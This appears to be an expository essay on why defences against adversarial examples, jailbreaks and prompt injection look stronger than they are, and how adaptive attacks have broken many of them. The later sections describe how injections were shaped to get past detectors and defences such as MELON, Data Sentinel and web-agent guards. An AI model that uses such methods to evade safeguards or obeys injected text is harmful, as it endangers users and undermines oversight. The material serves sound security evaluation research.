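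Weak attacks can be common in published papers even if no author responds to incentives. Suppose half of authors spend three weeks attacking their own defences out of conscience, and the other half never attack theirs. The careful authors drop the defences they break, so they publish less. Eight in nine of the breakable defences that get published then come from authors who never attacked them. This fits Carlini's view that bad evaluations can happen without anyone intending them.

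### When reviewers reward visible effort

Suppose reviewers value a paper more when its authors show more work on the attack, so that $V$ rises with $e$. The condition for more effort becomes

$$\pi p'(e)\,(rL - V(e)) + V'(e)\,[1-\pi p(e)] > c.$$

The new term is the extra value of a paper with more visible effort, multiplied by the chance that there is still a paper to publish. At $r=0.2$, the authors gain from the first week of attack if it raises the value of publication from 10 to more than about 12.3. A strict requirement can also get them to attack for longer. If reviewers reject every defence attacked for less than three weeks, the authors will do the three weeks, because they can expect 4.63 from doing so and nothing from refusing.

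But authors can also meet the requirement with three weeks of work that looks thorough but has no chance of finding a break, such as running several near-copies of the same attack. This reduces their payoff by the same 0.75 but never endangers the paper, so their expected payoff is 7.25. In this example, rewarding visible effort gives authors a higher expected payoff for useless work than for useful work, unless reviewers can tell the difference.

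After 2017, guidelines began to require adaptive attacks, and authors began to include them. But Tramèr and colleagues found that authors commonly reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one. A cynical author would do this to satisfy reviewers, but a sincere author who didn't know what else to try would do it too.

The rise in adaptive attacks also shows that authors care at least somewhat about testing. At $r=0.2$ the bare model predicts that authors will put no effort into attacks, but most put in some. They may have done so because reviewers expected it, or because they wanted to know whether the defence worked.

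### The uneven stopping rule

So far we have assumed that the authors decide in advance how long to attack. In practice they also decide after each result whether to believe it, and the conflict of interest can influence that decision even when they work hard on the attack.

When an attack on their own defence fails, researchers can record the result and stop. When it succeeds, they may look for a mistake in the attack code, or patch the defence and run the attack again. Each of these steps is reasonable by itself, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in applying them, so a failed attack deserves at least as much suspicion as a successful one.

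Suppose every version of a defence can be broken, and the authors' attack finds the break 70% of the time. If they test once, they will wrongly pass the defence 30% of the time. If they instead patch the defence after each successful attack and test again until an attack fails, the chance that one of the first five versions passes is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, assuming the patches do nothing and the tests are independent. If they required a single version to survive three independent attacks of the same strength, it would pass only 2.7% of the time.

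Patching is a normal way to improve a defence, and a patch may fix the weakness. But the test is misleading when the authors design an attack for one version and run it unchanged on the next, because the patch can stop that attack and leave the defence as easy to break as before. Readers see only the final version and its good result.

According to Carlini, a defence paper at IEEE S&P 2024 reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker could have kept accuracy at 83% by leaving every picture unchanged, so the higher figure pointed to a faulty attack. The authors attributed it to the defence, which they said removed noise from the pictures.

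They treated his successful attacks differently. When he changed one line of their evaluation code and the accuracy fell to 0%, they answered that the released code was incomplete and sent a version with a component the paper had not described. He broke this version by changing one line. They said the fix needed adjusting and eventually sent a version that differed from the previous one by about 300 lines, which he broke by disabling a single line. The authors may have sincerely believed in every fix. Because an outsider ran the attacks, each successful one became public, along with the patch that followed it. When authors go through the same cycle before submission, nobody else learns how many versions failed.

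## How an attack ends up too weak

An attack that fails on a breakable defence usually has an identifiable fault. For example, the search may have stopped too soon, or the attacker may have maximised the wrong quantity. Such an attack is under-optimised, meaning that more effort within the same threat model would have made it succeed. Every such fault raises the published robust accuracy, but the faults differ in how much work they take to repair and in whether a reader can tell too little effort from an honest mistake.

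### Ending the search early

PGD may stop at a low peak of the loss, so testers run it several times from random points and count a picture as broken if any run succeeds. Suppose every picture in a test set is breakable, so the true robust accuracy is zero, and each run succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that all $k$ runs fail on a given picture is $0.9^k$, which is also the robust accuracy the tester should expect to report.

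| Random starts | Reported accuracy if each start succeeds with probability 0.1 on every picture | Reported accuracy if the probability is 0.19 for half the pictures and 0.01 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten starts, which would still leave 35% here. The last column is probably more realistic, because some pictures are harder to break than others. The attack breaks the easy pictures first and then slows down, so authors may think they have reached the defence's true accuracy when the harder pictures are still left to break.

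*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a network to give similar class scores (logits) to pairs of pictures, such as a photograph and its attacked version. Two variants need less computation. One pairs ordinary pictures, and the other, logit squeezing, keeps the scores small. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own copies of these two variants and attacked them on MNIST digits, shifting pixel values by up to 76.5.

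| PGD settings | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 50, one start | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

The first row uses the default settings. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by over 65 points for logit squeezing but only about seven for adversarial training, so the default attack made the two defences look far more alike than they were. The second row also shows that some digits were harder to attack than others. Under logit squeezing, one start was enough to break about 61% of the digits. If all digits had been equally easy to break, ten starts would have left fewer than one in 10,000 unbroken, yet 5% survived 10,000 starts. Mosbach and colleagues show individual digits on which PGD succeeded only from a good starting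 point.

Step size matters because small steps can leave PGD stuck at the nearest local maximum of the loss. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence made of several networks trained to disagree with each other. Its authors had attacked it using ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the maximum change allowed to a pixel. Ten such steps can just move a pixel from its original value to the limit, but from a random starting point the best value may be up to twice as far away, too far for PGD to reach. That may be why the authors' attacks tended to work better from the original picture than from a random point, a result that Tramèr and colleagues found odd.

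Tripling the step size cut the accuracy of these networks from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack three times on each picture. They could get little further with PGD, so they switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. This attack cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times cut accuracy to 0%.

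A reader who sees "ten steps, one start" in a paper can tell that the search was short. A longer search takes more computing time but no more skill, which points to under-investment. But short searches often use the default settings of a respected attack, and authors may honestly believe that those are strong enough. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) gives readers more evidence by reporting a defended network's accuracy for increasing numbers of random starts, which levels off at nine starts. This levelling-off can mislead, as the last column of the restart example shows, but the authors evidently checked whether more starts would strengthen the attack.

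In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) raised the number of steps in the defence's published attack code from 20 to 100, which cut accuracy significantly. With their own version of PGD and up to 1,000 steps, they left 0.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly classified, against a claimed 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their own figures came from different models, which they had not released, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap was due to the short attack.

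### Maximising the wrong loss

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the attack program maximises a loss, and raising the loss does not always bring the picture closer to being mislabelled. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked gives each class a fixed target point and assigns a picture to the class whose point is nearest. Its authors attacked it with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls.

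In this network the winning class typically scored about 0 and the others about −200. When these scores are converted into probabilities, the losing classes get roughly $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which a computer at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The loss around such a picture is therefore flat, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a large constant, an old remedy for this problem, lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues instead moved each picture directly towards the target points of the wrong classes, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

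An attack can also be too weak because it maximises the wrong loss, even if that loss is easy to maximise. Another defence adds random noise to a picture and rejects the picture if the network's scores behave abnormally. PGD produces pictures that the network misclassifies with extreme confidence, which the defence detects, so running PGD for longer can make its pictures easier to catch. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detection rate, originally reported as 71.4%, fell to 17%, and to 0% once the attack also took the noise into account. One of the attacks in the original evaluation had already allowed for the noise, but it still used the unsuitable loss.

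Maximising the wrong loss looks more like an honest mistake than searching too briefly does, because authors can spend months on it. A reader can find the mistake only by comparing the loss with the defence's decision rule, and a mismatch does not prove that the attack was weak. For example, one defence takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker has to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly attacked it with a loss that averaged all three, and still cut its accuracy to 1.5%.

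Even experts can find it difficult to work out why somebody else's attack was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the researchers behind a speech recognition defence had attacked it using one weight to balance two goals that needed a weight each. Tramèr's group could not check this because the researchers had not released the code for that attack. The group's own attack then worked with a single weight, so the weakness probably had another cause.

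### Old attacks and missing components

Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, uses a cipher to explain why testing a defence only against old attacks is too weak. If a cipher shifts each letter forward by 13 places, an attacker can read the messages by shifting the letters back by 13. Changing the cipher's shift to 14 defeats that attack but adds no security, because the attacker can shift back by 14 instead. Carlini adds that well over half of more than 200 defence papers had already stopped attackers who were restricted to existing methods, so another defence that does the same is no advance.

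Authors who reuse an existing attack may still have worked hard. ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, resembles several earlier defences that had failed. Its authors ran many attacks, including one that had beaten such defences and two of their own design. But they did not properly allow for the random deletions at each step, and their own two attacks did worse than the borrowed one. Lack of effort seems a poor explanation for these results. However, a long list of attacks is not evidence of effort, since three of those used on the networks trained to disagree were close variants of PGD. A reader who recognises a borrowed attack by its name still cannot tell why it was borrowed.

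An attack can also leave out one component of the defence. The high-level guided denoiser cleans a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Its authors prepared adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then sent them through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this attack on ImageNet, with shifts of up to 2, accuracy was 75%. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, it fell to 0%. Gradients pass through the denoiser normally, so there was no technical obstacle to attacking the whole network. The defence had won a contest against attackers who knew nothing about it, which was good evidence for that setting, but its authors were wrong to present the same kind of attack as a white-box test.

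Readers may need the code to discover such an omission. Another defence mixes each picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores over the mixtures. The main text of its paper described an attack that averages several finished adversarial examples, while the appendix described a better one that averages gradients during the search. Tramèr and colleagues found from the code that the authors had run the attack in the main text. When Tramèr's team included the mixing in every step, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. The appendix suggests that the authors knew of a better method, but it doesn't show why they didn't use it.

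Some authors assume an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that flags pictures to which a statistical model assigns a low probability. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary pictures, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples from an unaware attacker. When they added the detector's measure to the attack's loss, the detector caught none.

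This restriction is usually the easiest to see, because authors have to state or imply it when they describe the attacker. They choose it, so it can't be a coding error, but it may still rest on a misunderstanding. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker. They note that an earlier attack paper by two well-known researchers included one only to show that some defences failed even against it. Later researchers cited that paper to justify the restriction, and its authors regretted not making their purpose clear.

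### Gradients that lead nowhere

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients less useful to the attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and distinguished three forms of it.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest ten, and the loss is three times the rounded value. A pixel of 52 becomes 50, giving a loss of 150. Raising the pixel to 52.1 doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising it to 56, which is within a permitted shift of 8, would round it to 60 and increase the loss to 180.

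Athalye and colleagues' answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network calculates its output in a forward pass through its layers and its gradients in a backward pass through the same layers. BPDA runs the real defence forwards but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute on the way back. If the step $g$ leaves pictures nearly unchanged, the substitute can be no change at all, so that

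$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

In the example, the attacker calculates the loss at the rounded value, finds a slope of 3 there and raises the pixel. With steps of 1, the fourth step reaches 56. BPDA's gradient is approximate, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The forward pass has to remain exact, because using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack far weaker on one defence and useless on another.

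Gradients can be shattered by accident. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked took logarithms of quantities it had just calculated with exponentials. These operations largely cancel out in exact mathematics, but on a computer they made the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed them and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Repeating the attack several times, aiming for different wrong labels, reduced it to below 5%. The original authors had argued that their results ruled out gradient masking, and an honest mistake is a natural explanation for the error.

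**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to decide which of two networks to use. Raising a certain pixel raises the loss by 3 per unit in the first network and lowers it by 1 in the second, so raising the pixel helps the attacker on average. But an attacker who draws one network at each step and follows the sign of its gradient will raise the pixel half the time and lower it half the time, making no progress on average.

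Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the defence's randomness before each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x).$$

With ten draws, the average in the coin example points upwards about 95% of the time. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against a defence that switches off random parts of the network, and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Its authors had tried only one step with one draw. If a defence is both random and impossible to differentiate, an attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

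Another defence resizes each picture at random and adds a random border. Its authors attacked it using a small fixed set of sizes and borders, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. In this case readers could see from the paper that the authors had left a stronger attack untried. The authors may well have believed that it was impossible.

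**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times. The gradient through this chain is the product of one factor per stage. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks to about $10^{-30}$ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about $10^{17}$. PixelDefend repeatedly adjusts a picture to make it more probable under a statistical model. The PixelDefend paper ruled out an attack on the whole chain because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the chain on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% the paper had claimed.

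Uesato and colleagues reached almost the same figure, 10%, with a different method. Their attack, SPSA, estimates a direction without using the network's gradients. It makes random changes to all the pixels at once, measures how the loss changes, and combines the results of many such trials. Because the two methods are unrelated and their results agree, neither result is likely to be a fluke.

These techniques don't always succeed. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the nearest one an image generator can produce, BPDA worked only 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind the defence fails completely in theory and that only its imperfect execution protects it, but they still measured 55% accuracy.

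### Rewarding a model for hiding

So far, the weak attack has only measured a finished defence. Authors also use attacks to train models and to choose between versions, and Uesato and colleagues point out that a weak attack can then make the defence itself worse. With $L$ for a model's true worst-case loss and $\hat L$ for its loss under the authors' attack, the definition of obscurity gives

$$\hat L = L - \text{obscurity}.$$

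Authors who choose the model with the lowest $\hat L$ therefore favour models that obstruct the attack as well as models that are robust. Suppose three versions have true robust accuracies of 40%, 30% and 5%, but a weak attack leaves them with 42%, 50% and 60%. The authors would publish the third version, which is the least robust, and discard the first, which is the most robust. This can happen without their intending it or knowing anything about gradient masking, as long as they keep whichever version scores highest.

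Thermometer encoding seems to be an example. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes in the value usually leave the row unchanged, which shatters the gradient. The authors built a special attack for this encoding, trained their network against it and reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with BPDA, well below the 47% they measured for ordinary adversarial training with PGD. The network had learned to resist the attack used in training, but a better attack could still fool it.

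Training against an attack does not have to end this way. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to look for hidden weaknesses in a network trained with PGD. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under PGD, and PGD failed while SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of pictures. They chose the other defences in their study because they suspected them of obscurity, so their results show that hidden weaknesses occur but not how often.

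Readers can tell from a paper that its authors used the same attack for training and testing, but usually not how many versions of the defence they tried or whether a discarded version was more robust. Even an author who runs the final test carefully may have chosen a less robust model weeks earlier.

### Old prompts and small budgets

Attacks on language models can be too weak in all these ways, but Nasr and colleagues mainly criticised tests that relied on old attack texts or on generic search programs run with little computation.

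Developers can even build a defence around a fixed list of old attack texts. One method, RPO, uses known attacks and some automated ones to search for a protective instruction to add to the model's prompt. As with the thermometer network, the search favours whatever works against the attacks it includes. When Nasr and colleagues trained a second language model to write new jailbreaks against RPO, 98% of them succeeded. Readers can easily see that authors used an old list, but they can't easily tell whether the authors considered it a serious test or a convenient one.

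The generic search program is often greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a short string that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. At each step it uses gradients to propose replacement tokens, tries many candidate strings on the model and keeps the best. The usual 500 steps take 256,000 queries for each string. By comparison, a thorough PGD attack on a picture, with ten starts of 1,000 steps, needs 10,000 gradient calculations, usually on a much smaller network.

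Suppose a research group has 100 forbidden requests to test and can run 100 queries a second. Optimising a separate string for each request takes 25.6 million queries, or about three days. If the defence is random and the group averages over ten draws, the same test takes a month. Every new version of the defence or change in the attack's settings needs another run. Cutting the search from 500 steps to 50 reduces the three days to seven hours. The shorter search will probably also find fewer successful strings, which makes the defence look better.

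Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to break, they argue, is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break the defence in 24 hours. This standard is hard for a small university group to meet, and many of the people who set it work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have far more computing power. But a real attacker's budget does not depend on what the defenders could spend on testing.

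More computing power would not be enough if the search program is poorly suited to the defence. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, the two prompt-based defences that had done well against static attacks.

If a paper reports only the attack's success rate, readers can't tell whether a failed search ran for 50 steps or 500. Reporting the number of steps and queries would let them see if the budget was small, but not whether the authors ran out of money or were satisfied with the result.

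## What happened when others attacked published defences

Outside researchers have re-tested dozens of published defences since 2017, and most of the defences scored lower than first reported. Some gave no protection, others still helped but less than their authors had claimed, and a few held up.

### Re-evaluations before 2025

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered pictures. They wrote new loss functions for these detectors and got past all ten. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof, so they can't have picked only the easy targets. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye's group broke six of these completely and one in part. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

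Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences by hand, each to illustrate a different idea. If two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They published the results for every defence they selected. All thirteen lost accuracy, and most ended up no more accurate under attack than a comparable model without the defence. Because the sample was not random, it can't be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

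The same problem appeared outside image classification. A graph neural network classifies items partly by their links, for example scientific papers by what they cite, and an attacker can add or remove links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and attacked seven of the best known. Most of the seven did little or no better than an undefended network. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, re-tested five defences meant to stop an attacker from working out whose records are in a model's training data. Earlier tests had used weak attacks and averaged leakage over all records, which hides the few people most exposed. Aerni's group used stronger attacks, measured the leakage for those people, and found about ten times as much.

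### Language models since 2025

More recent re-evaluations mostly concern language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences later that year. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a defence outside the model that checks each action the assistant tries to take. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for assistants that browse websites.

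| Re-evaluation | Defences | Earlier result | Result of the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors of altered pictures | No common figure | Attacks got past all ten |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | All nine unproven white-box defences at ICLR 2018 | PixelDefend, for example: 46% accuracy | PixelDefend: 9%; six of the nine broken, one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen from three conferences, each with a different idea | Networks trained to disagree, for example: 48% accuracy | Those networks: 0%; all thirteen lost accuracy |
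| Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2022 | Seven well-known graph defences out of 49 | No common figure | Little or no gain over an undefended network for most |
| Aerni and colleagues, 2024 | Five privacy defences | Low average leakage | About ten times as much leakage |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Eight against prompt injection | No common figure | Attack success above 50% for all eight |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Twelve against jailbreaks and prompt injection, chosen for variety | Attack success near zero for most | Above 90% for most |
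| Narisetty and colleagues, 2026 | Progent | Attack success of 4.2% with a standard attack | 2.6% with an adaptive attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Eleven defence set-ups for agents that read a page's code as well as its image | Average attack success of 81% before adapting the attack | 92% after adapting it |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own twelve results are not comparable, because they generally used the test from each defence's original paper.

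### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attacks they thought most likely to succeed. They used gradient search only against RPO, the protective instruction built from old attacks, and the search succeeded in 96% of cases. Against several other defences, they trained a language model to write attacks. In each session, the model wrote a text, received the defended system's response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and used the scores to train the model to write more successful texts.

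The researchers attacked most of the prompt injection defences with an evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new variants of earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after at most 800 queries. The fourth kind of attack was a public contest. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

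Three of the twelve defences train the model itself to resist attacks. One of these is MetaSecAlign, whose developers reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured a success rate of 5% with a static attack and 96% with their search. Their trained attacker succeeded in every case against StruQ, another defence against prompt injection, and against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Many of the successful injections were written to look like messages from the system. Narisetty and colleagues cite another group that adapted the GCG search to StruQ and reached success rates of 80% to 100%. The same attack on SecAlign, a related defence, reached 88% on one set of tasks but only 46% on another.

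Four other defences use a separate detector to screen what goes into or comes out of the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The search program received each detector's confidence score, which someone attacking a commercial product might not get. But contestants with much less feedback still produced 123 successful injections in the strictest setting. Many successful texts looked like ordinary office notices, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also stop many genuine messages.

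MELON relies on the attacker not knowing its design. It runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the assistant's tools returned. If the assistant tries to take the same action both times, MELON treats the instruction as having come from the returned material and flags it. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time despite MELON. The search reached 76% without any information about the defence, because by chance it found texts that worked only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search program a description of how MELON works, it soon wrote injections that take effect only if the task is not a summary, and the rate rose to 95%. Most of the increase came from the search itself, so MELON would have been weak even if its design had stayed secret.

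Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defence treats this as a sign that the text has taken control of the model. Its developers reported that it caught almost every attack they tested, including some adaptive ones. The trained attacker got past it in every case by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

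The attacker's early attempts against Data Sentinel all scored badly. Partway through training it found a few that partly worked, and its score then rose steeply. If the researchers had stopped before that point, Data Sentinel would have looked like a strong defence.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they attacked common ways of protecting secrets in a model's instructions. After 25 rounds of attack, none of the protected systems had leaked all its secrets. In longer runs, every defence that relied on instructing the model or screening its input failed within 300 rounds, usually jumping suddenly from almost no leakage to nearly complete leakage. The one that lasted longest, until round 277, put security rules at both the start and the end of the model's instructions. Authors who see no progress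 after a day of attacking may therefore be as far from breaking the defence as they think, or only one attempt away.

### What the human contest measured

The contest had over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks. The organisers paired tasks with ten models and five defences, and ran each task with and without its defence. Participants wrote a text that the assistant would come across while working, then watched its reasoning and actions. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants had a reason to keep shortening their attacks after they had succeeded.

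Participants beat every challenge. Both they and the search program attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The program succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try each combination while the program had one run. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that the program would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

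The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share from 11.1% to 0.4%. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. With PromptGuard, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector that only blocks texts is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried. The contest is good evidence that people could break these defences, but not of how much each defence helped.

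### Useless, or only weaker than claimed

We have to compare a broken defence with the undefended system under the same attack to find out whether it gives any protection. Nasr and colleagues made this comparison for the AgentDojo defences.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
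| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

Spotlighting gave Gemini 2.5 Pro almost no protection against this attacker, whose search succeeded 99% of the time with it and 100% without it. Prompt Sandwiching and PromptGuard did little better. PIGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 71%, but the assistant also completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Even a filter that blocked messages at random would stop some attacks, so this result doesn't show that PIGuard recognises attacks well enough to be useful. Showing that would require adjusting PIGuard to let most harmless messages through and then attacking it again.

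The results for GPT-5 Mini are less clear. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference that is probably too large to be chance over 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement. Their results for the other models support this, but their result for GPT-5 Mini does not. In the contest, Spotlighting made no consistent difference to attacks on GPT-5 Mini, although that was for a single task. Spotlighting may only have made successful texts harder to find, and a longer search might have found more of them.

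The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Authors who tested a new defence on this model with that attack could therefore report an attack success rate of 0% even if the defence did nothing. If they also reported the result for the undefended model, readers could see that the test did not distinguish a good defence from a useless one.

A defence can also slow an attacker without stopping the attack. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training. The search succeeded in 100% of cases on the original model and 96% on MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The extra training slowed the attack, but an attacker who can send 14 queries can usually send 37.

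### A new kind of attack can be enough

Web agents are assistants that browse websites for a user. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks in which a harmless-looking pop-up, such as a sign-in notice, has a button that leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file. The destination appears in the page's code but not on the screen. The researchers made 180 pages with these pop-ups for each of two types of agent. They then gave a language model up to ten attempts per page to adapt the pop-up's wording and appearance to each defence, using feedback from earlier attempts. They also tested the defences on older pop-ups that openly state the malicious task.

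The following success rates are for agents that can read both a picture of the page and its code.

| Defence | Older pop-ups | New pages | New pages adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

All three defences stopped every older attack, but WARD, a detector trained to recognise malicious pages, failed on the new pages before anyone had adapted them to it. Its perfect score was specific to pop-ups that displayed their malicious purpose. An author could have discovered this without any optimisation, by writing a different kind of static attack. Attackers have little reason to state their purpose on the screen, so the failure matters even if WARD's developers never promised to stop pop-ups with hidden destinations.

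SnapGuard seemed to work on the new pages until the researchers adapted them. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on image complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots happened to push most pages below the threshold, so it had stopped many attacks for a reason that had little to do with their content. The researchers got around it on most pages within ten attempts.

Zhang and colleagues don't report an undefended result for the model in this table, though they tried adapted pages on two other models without a defence. Three detectors give a rough idea of what it would be, because they raised no alarms on the new pages before adaptation and allowed between 94% and 96% of attacks on the adapted ones. By that comparison, SnapGuard and DeAction still helped a little. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's request, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless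 pages.

The researchers also retrained WARD on their own attack pages. The success rate of the unadapted pages fell from 87.0% to 0%, but the retrained detector raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups. The 0% comes from the kind of attack they had used in training, so it is no better evidence of robustness than WARD's original 0% on the older pop-ups. To find out whether the detector had become more robust, they would have to adapt the pages to the retrained version.

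### Adversarial training

The best-supported exception among the image defences is adversarial training in which the developers re-optimise the attack at every step. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group left its accuracy within two percentage points of the group's own figure. The PixelDefend paper had claimed a similar accuracy, but its defence lost most of it when others attacked it.

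The training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

At each step, the training program takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current network, and adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on the altered pictures. For the next batch, it runs the attack again on the adjusted network. If the last adjustment only stopped one particular set of altered pictures, the new attack can find others for the network to learn from. A fixed collection of attacks can't do this, so the network may learn to recognise the collection. Nasr and colleagues use this contrast to explain why MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed although their developers had trained on attacks.

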